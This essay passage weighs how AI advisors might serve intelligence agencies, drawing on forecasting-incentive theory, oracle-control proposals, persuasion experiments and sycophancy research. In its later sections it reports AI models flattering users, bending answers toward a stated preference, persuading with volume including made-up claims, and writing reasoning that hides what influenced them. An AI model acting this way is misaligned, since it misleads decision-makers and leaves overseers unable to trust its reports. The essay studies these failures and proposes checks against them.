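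Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that switching to another standard scoring formula will not solve the problem. If the leader picks the policy with the highest stated chance of success, no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically gives the adviser the right incentives. Two remedies work, but they have drawbacks.

The first is to choose partly at random. The leader picks the higher-rated policy 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, so either forecast might be tested. A lie about A would still rarely be detected, so the leader must also divide each score by the probability with which he picked that policy. A forecast he tests one time in ten then counts ten times as much, and the adviser does best by being honest about both policies.

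The second remedy is to reward the adviser partly for results. One simple version takes one point off his penalty if the policy succeeds. If the policy's true chance of success is *q* and he states it as *p*, his expected penalty becomes (*p* − *q*)² − *q*². The first term is smallest when he states the true chance, and the second lowers his penalty most when the leader picks the policy most likely to succeed.

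| How the leader grades the adviser | Expected penalty if honest | Expected penalty if he rates A at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the policy picked | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| The same, with a 10% chance of picking the lower-rated policy | 0.230 | 0.092 |
| The same, with each score divided by the chance of that pick | 0.298 | 0.538 |
| Brier score on the policy picked, less 1 if it succeeds | −0.25 | −0.0025 |

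Choosing at random lowers the leader's chance of success even when the adviser is honest. With a 10% chance of picking B, it falls from 50% to 45.5%. If he cuts the chance of picking B to 1%, he loses less than half a point, but he then has to multiply the scores from those rare picks by 100, and one unlucky result could outweigh the rest of the adviser's record. Yiling Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), where many forecasters bet on the results of each option. To keep the forecasters honest, the decision-maker must give every available action some chance of being chosen, and lowering that chance raises the most he might have to pay out.

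A government could accept drawing lots for small programmes that it repeats often, such as training courses or agricultural aid. But no president would or should decide whether to invade Cuba that way.

Paying by results avoids the lottery, but it gives the adviser a stake in the policy. Policymakers might like that, since Kent knew that they distrusted advisers who ran no risk themselves. Davis quotes Kent's joke that "the Light Brigade's G-2," its intelligence officer, must have been high on the list of survivors. But once the leader has picked a policy, an adviser who profits from its success has a reason to report that it is succeeding, so somebody else would have to judge the result. Paying by results also makes advisers hard to compare, since one who works on a hopeless problem will score badly however good his advice.

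Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer identified another problem in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020). In their setting, an expert recommends an action and forecasts its consequences, and the principal follows the recommendation. They showed that any payments that secure an honest recommendation amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Such payments can also make him reveal how good he expects the result to be overall, but they cannot give him a positive reason to be honest about anything else. A president needs to know more than the overall expectation, because two policies might be equally good on average even if one would do no harm if it failed and the other carried a small chance of war alongside a large chance of success.

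Competition among advisers doesn't guarantee honest forecasts either. Suppose an agency earns credit for improving on the leader's existing forecasts, which correctly give policy A a 50% chance of success and give another policy, C, 10%. The agency knows that C's true chance is 45%. If it says so, the leader still picks A and the agency earns nothing. If it says 51%, he picks C, and the agency gets credit for a forecast much closer to the truth than 10%. A bonus for success cancels out, because the old forecast and the new one would both have earned it. Othman and Sandholm proved that this kind of incentive to exaggerate is unavoidable in such a market when the leader simply picks the policy with the highest forecast chance of success.

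For most large decisions, then, a government cannot grade contingent predictions by their results alone, so it also has to examine the reasoning behind them, as Kent would have wanted. As an easy way to do this, the 1963 consultants suggested that someone occasionally reread a whole series of related estimates to look for persistent biases and inconsistencies. When they did so for Cuba, they found that the September estimators had reversed the earlier view that missiles there would bring Moscow little gain. The estimators had not told readers about the change, and one of the consultants missed it even when reading the estimates in order.

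Analysts can also state the assumptions that connect American action to the foreign response, and choose assumptions that can be checked against later evidence whatever policy the United States adopts. If the September estimators had written that Soviet leaders understood how Americans felt about Cuba, and explained why they thought so, a reader could have asked the embassy in Moscow for evidence that week.

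## Which view suits an AI advisor?

American intelligence agencies now use AI for some of the work Kent and Kendall disagreed about, though by their public account it mostly sorts material for people to judge. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, where they would go through incoming material and flag trends for a person to review. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts, but it will help draft key judgments." It would also compare drafts with the tradecraft standards.

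These promises are hard to reconcile because an estimate's key judgements are the result of the thinking. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft can still reject it, but he is checking a conclusion instead of reaching his own, and on a deadline he may not check it carefully.

Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and that year used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. Neither account gives the report's subject. Some intelligence reports write up what a source supplied and make no estimate, so this one may not have contained a judgement.

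The government wants the agencies to adopt AI faster. *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* (MeriTalk) describes a memorandum of 5 June 2026 in which President Trump gave them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency plans a new AI centre, due to be fully working in January 2027. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

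Some CIA strategists have proposed a role for AI that resembles Kendall's idea of intelligence. In *Emergent Intelligence*, an essay that gives their own views and not the agency's, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) want teams of people and AI to "persistently shape adversary behavior." The teams would try subtle interventions, watch what happened and adapt. Eventually AI would act on its own to find and exploit opportunities to influence an adversary.

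Kendall would have liked the aim but probably not the arrangement, because the teams would make decisions within their missions without referring them upward, and he wanted elected leaders to understand the situation and choose. Kent would likely have objected that the plan could blur the line between analysis and advocacy, a concern Russo raises in the newsletter *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* (2026).

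### An advisor with no stake in the choice

Kent worried that analysts would come to share the hopes of the people they worked for. A government might avoid this by using an AI advisor that answers questions about the world and gains nothing from what anyone does with the answers.

AI researchers call a system that only answers questions an *oracle*. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to control one in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They warned that an oracle can still do harm by influencing people through its answers. For example, an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts might make self-fulfilling ones.

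Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). At random, a machine occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and only these hidden answers count towards the oracle's reward. The oracle then has no reason to choose an answer for its effect on readers, because nobody reads the answers that are rewarded. But it also learns to forecast what will happen if nobody sees the forecast, while a president needs to know what will happen once he reads it and acts on it.

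Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors made a more ambitious proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it *Scientist AI*, a system meant to explain the world rather than act in it or please people. One part would generate theories that could account for the data. Another would answer questions by weighing what each theory implies:

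P(answer given the data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory given the data)

Suppose the system assigns a 70% probability to the theory that French governments fall over prices, and 30% to the theory that they fall over quarrels inside the coalition. The price theory implies a 40% chance that the present government will last the year, and the quarrel theory implies 80%. The system's answer is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80%, or 52%. An analyst can also see that the theories lead to different forecasts, and look for evidence that would favor one over the other.

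A system built this way would treat a leader's opinion as something to explain. If a president says Venezuela directs a gang, he may have seen good evidence, or he may need the claim for a court case. The system would weigh both explanations instead of agreeing with him.

This design would provide much of what Kent wanted from keeping analysts at a distance, and the advisor could also answer Kendall's questions. With American aid, the French government's chance of survival might be 90% if the price theory is right, and would still be 80% if the quarrel theory is right. The advisor's overall estimate would rise from 52% to 87%, which would show the president how much the aid could change. Kent and Kendall both supposed that analysts who studied American choices would have to be closer to the people making them, but an AI advisor could consider those choices without caring which one the president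 made.

Scientist AI is a proposal, however, and the agencies are buying commercial models that companies have trained to be helpful to users. Even a disinterested system could mislead a leader who used it to search for a policy. Suppose he asks it to rate 100 policies that all have a 50% chance of success, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 62% or 63%, because the leader has picked the policy with the largest upward error. He can largely correct for this by asking for a new estimate of the top-rated policy, provided the errors are independent.

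### An advisor that knows the leader's problem

An AI advisor that had been told what an official was trying to do could relieve the shortage of guidance that both Kent and Kendall complained about. An official with no time for the liaison machinery can describe his problem to it in a few sentences, read the answer and correct the question. Once he tells it what he stands to gain or lose, it can fit its work to his decision.

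Speed would help too, especially with a president who works as informally as Kennedy did. An AI advisor could compare three options in the few minutes between meetings. It could also explain them to Kendall's "politically responsible laymen" at whatever length they wanted, and they could ask for the explanation again without having to feel embarrassed. In *ai and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as a job that decision-makers delegate because they cannot observe and interpret the whole world themselves. An AI advisor would let them do some of that interpreting themselves.

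But an advisor that can explain options quickly and in detail may also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI still changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

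The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

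In another of the experiments, professional fundraisers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. The AI's effect on policy opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations. But a president who decides on the afternoon of the conversation would feel the full initial effect.

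The researchers had told the AI to persuade, and the people it talked to were members of the public with no staff to check its claims. An AI advisor told only to inform a minister might sway him much less. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI persuaded people mostly by giving them information, so an advisor could push a leader towards an option just by explaining that option at greater length and in more detail. Equal word limits for each option would be a simple precaution, but they would also remove some of the detail that makes this kind of advisor attractive.

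### The pull of approval

Human analysts can lose promotions over what they write, and The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* reports that some in the American agencies now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views for fear of retaliation. An AI advisor has no promotion to lose, but it can acquire a similar habit in training: *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear.

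In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

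Kent would have recognised most of this story, in which users pressed a thumbs-up button and got flattery they hadn't asked for. But OpenAI was diagnosing one failed update, and researchers disagree about what causes sycophancy in general. *SWAY* (2026), a study of how to measure and reduce sycophancy, cites work that traces it to datasets of people's preferred answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines when sycophancy emerges in training, disputes that explanation in its title. Early research summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often, so user approval may be only one of the causes.

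Companies that supply AI advisors also risk losing government contracts. MeriTalk reports that Trump's memorandum lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy aims. His administration had already ordered agencies to stop using the tools of Anthropic, an AI company that refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has sued. That dispute was about how the government could use the tools, not what answers they gave, and the White House says it will never use AI to "embed ideological bias." But a supplier that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to train its model to give answers officials like.

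Researchers in 2025 found sycophancy in every kind of question they tried. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Users also trusted the sycophantic models more. A leader who tried several AI advisors and kept his favourite might therefore end up with the one that agreed with him most.

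However, a changed answer is not always a worse one, and a good advisor should change its mind when someone points out a mistake. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025), whose results *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites, challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, but went from right to wrong in only 14.7% of cases. In most of the other changes, the user's objection led the model to the right answer.

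Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and made the broader criticism that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This omission matters less for an AI advisor than for a chatbot, because a minister can be misled by an answer that seems frank to him. He needs to know whether his own opinion changed the answer.

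It is less clear how much sycophancy harms decisions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. When the AI chose examples that fitted a person's current guess, the person grew more confident without getting closer to the rule. An unmodified model did about as much harm as one told to be sycophantic. People who saw examples drawn at random from all those that fitted the true rule discovered it about five times as often.

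*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which the useful information in a model's answers outweighed the flattery. The standard model was measurably sycophantic, but people who consulted it made less polarised decisions and, where there was a right answer, more accurate ones on average. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect on polarisation.

The results are compatible, because flattery does the most damage when the AI controls which evidence a person sees. In the number game, someone with the wrong rule in mind could see many true but unhelpful examples. The same could happen to a president looking into Brother Nepomuk if his AI advisor found only documents about missionary work. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also warns that its result may not hold where people's identity or pride is involved, as it usually is in a president's foreign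 policy.

### Asking the same question with and without the preference

An agency can test whether a leader's preference changes an AI advisor's answer by asking the same question twice, once with the preference stated and once without. This test doesn't work properly on a human analyst, because he can't forget the preference once he knows it, and a colleague who doesn't know it will differ from him in other ways too.

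An agency could ask a model how likely it is that Maduro's government directed Tren de Aragua, using three versions of the request with the same evidence. One version gives no preference, another adds that the president wants the answer to be yes, and the third adds that he wants it to be no. Models vary from run to run, so the agency asks each version 100 times. Suppose the average probability is 12% with no preference, 30% when the president wants a yes and 9% when he wants a no. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 18-point rise is far too large to be chance, and since the evidence was the same, the added sentence must have caused it. The 3-point fall is less certain.

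If that sentence included the president's *belief* that Maduro directed the gang, a sensible advisor might raise its estimate, because presidents see secret reports. The sentence should therefore include only what the president wants. Any report he has seen should go into the file for all three versions.

We can only infer that this check would work on intelligence questions, because the closest published tests use other material. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had models judge the opinions and actions in online posts, then gave them each post again as if the writer were talking to them. Another model classified whether the replies agreed with the writer, so that a polite tone would not count as agreement. This test captures the shift from judge to adviser, but the models' instructions also changed when the user was present, which could account for part of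 the difference in their responses.

*SWAY* comes closer to isolating the preference. It tested six models on three sets of questions, comparing each model's outputs when the user took different stances. The models shifted further towards the user when he expressed more certainty, and commands had the strongest and most consistent effect. A president's staff usually sound certain of what he wants, and in the Venezuelan case the analysts received an order to "rethink." People in government may therefore address an AI advisor in the way most likely to bias it.

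Telling the model to be honest is a poor substitute for hiding the preference. In *SWAY*, a general instruction not to be sycophantic sometimes increased sycophancy, though asking the model to reason about how it would answer if the user took another view worked better. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) may help explain why. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and in these experiments the user's opinion reached the place where the model forms its answer several layers before the model retrieved that answer. The opinion then biased the retrieval, so the model had no earlier honest answer to return to when asked.

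A leader also can't rely on reading the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a biased one may not write that it was following the president's wishes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows why the written reasoning needs an outside check. Chen and colleagues could tell that the explanations were incomplete only because they had the answers without the hint to compare.

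Deleting the sentence that states a preference may also not be enough to hide it. Some products remember earlier conversations, so an agency has to start with an empty memory. Trump's proclamation about the gang was public, so a model may have learned of it in training or may find it through a search. A question such as "How strong is the evidence that Maduro directs the gang?" can also reveal which answer the person asking would like. If the model has already inferred the preference, both versions may be biased in the same way, so a small difference between them does not prove that either is right.

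### Can AI forecast well enough?

Neither sort of AI advisor is much use unless its judgements are good. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives 2024 Brier scores, where lower is better, for ForecastBench, a test using questions about real events. Superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records, scored 0.096, and the general public scored 0.121. The best AI model scored 0.136 alone and 0.122 when it could see a human crowd's forecasts.

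Research from 2025 found that AI still lagged behind the best human forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a study of 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, in which leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than always giving the events' overall frequency as the forecast. Further training and larger models narrowed the gap with superforecasters but did not close it.

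An agency could correct an AI advisor's overconfidence much as Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian analysts' excessive caution, but only if it recorded the AI's probabilities and the outcomes.

A newer test looks better for AI, though it covered football. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) followed seven models through a tournament of 104 matches. In forecasts made two hours before kick-off with access to outside information, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.497, against 0.498 for the bookmakers' final odds. These scores add up the errors on a win, a draw and a loss, so they look much worse than scores for yes-or-no questions. Giving each result a one-in-three chance would have scored 0.667.

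Matching the bookmakers is impressive, but a model that can look things up may partly copy their odds. Nobody publishes odds on most of the questions that reach an intelligence agency. Football matches also follow fixed rules and finish the same day, and both teams' previous results are public. Analysts forecasting what Khrushchev would do in Cuba had none of these advantages.

The seven models' forecasts also rarely differed by much, so combining them improved on the average model by only 0.0047. An agency that used several of them for second opinions would learn less than it might expect.

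### One run for the estimate, another for the options

Davis's plan to have analysts switch between estimating and helping with policy was awkward for an office with only one expert on France. With AI, the office can run its expert twice. It could proceed like this:

1. An official lists the decision and the options. Someone outside the leader's office turns them into neutral questions and assembles the evidence.
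2. A *blind run* of the AI receives the questions and the evidence, but not the leader's preferences or his earlier conversations. It estimates the chance of each outcome under each option.
3. An *options run* receives those estimates together with the leader's aims and limits. It compares the options and can suggest others, but it must quote the blind run's probabilities unchanged.
4. A new blind run estimates the chances for any option that the options run has added.

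In the French example, the blind run might estimate that the government has an 80% chance of lasting the year with American aid and a 40% chance without it. The options run takes into account the president's doubt that Congress will pay, and suggests a loan at a third of the cost. Because it may be biased toward saying that the loan will work almost as well as the aid, another blind run estimates the chance with the loan, at 65%. The president can then decide whether the aid's extra 15 percentage points are worth the money.

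This arrangement combines parts of Kent's and Kendall's views. The blind run is kept separate from the leader's wishes, as Kent wanted, but it estimates the effects of American choices, as Kendall wanted. The options run can work as closely with the leader as he likes, because it cannot change the probabilities. For an AI advisor, this seems better than choosing one view for the whole job. Companies have already built systems that can take both roles, and a second run costs little compared with a second analyst.

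The division should expose the AI equivalent of a "line." If the options run gave the president's favourite policy a 90% chance of success and the blind run had given it 65%, anyone comparing the two would see the difference. It should also expose a warning exaggerated to make a reluctant leader act. Nobody seems to have tried the procedure in an intelligence agency, so these benefits are inferences from the research on sycophancy, and they depend on someone comparing the runs.

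An options run could still flatter the president without changing any probabilities. It might put the loan first, describe its benefits over two pages and mention only in the last line that French newspapers would call it an insult. The research on affirming users' actions found that sycophancy could appear even when a model rejected a user's explicit claims. An editor who checked only the probabilities would miss this flattery, so a person, or another run that does not know which option the president prefers, would have to check whether the comparison is balanced.

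Both runs can also make the same mistake. If every run's estimate has the same typical error and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging two runs reduces the error variance by only 5%, and averaging 100 reduces it by just under 10%. With independent errors, the reductions would be 50% and 99%. Two copies of one model learned from the same text and would read the same file, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated. In September 1962, both might have made the same mistake as Kent's office, and hiding Kennedy's preferences would not have helped.

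Using a model from another company would help, but the football forecasts suggest it might not help much. Human analysts with their own sources are probably a better check on a shared error, especially if they write down their estimates before they see the AI's. That is a reason to keep analysts even if AI forecasts become more accurate than theirs.

The leader or his staff can defeat the procedure by asking again until they get the answer they want. If one blind run in ten puts the loan's chance of success above 80%, a staff member who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one such answer. He can then show the president that answer and delete the rest. Officials can already look through the agencies' papers for one they like, but AI would make the search much quicker. An agency could prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance, reporting their average and keeping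 a record that the leader's staff cannot change.

Errors in the question itself are the hardest to catch. If Clayton had asked how many Chinese were starving that year, a blind run could have given him an excellent answer, and an options run could have found the best way to deliver the grain. Neither run would have had to address whether the famine was chronic. An agency could assign a separate run to ask hard questions, as Kent wanted one employee to do, and have it list the facts that would most change the decision. The agency would still need someone willing to tell the leader he had asked the wrong question.
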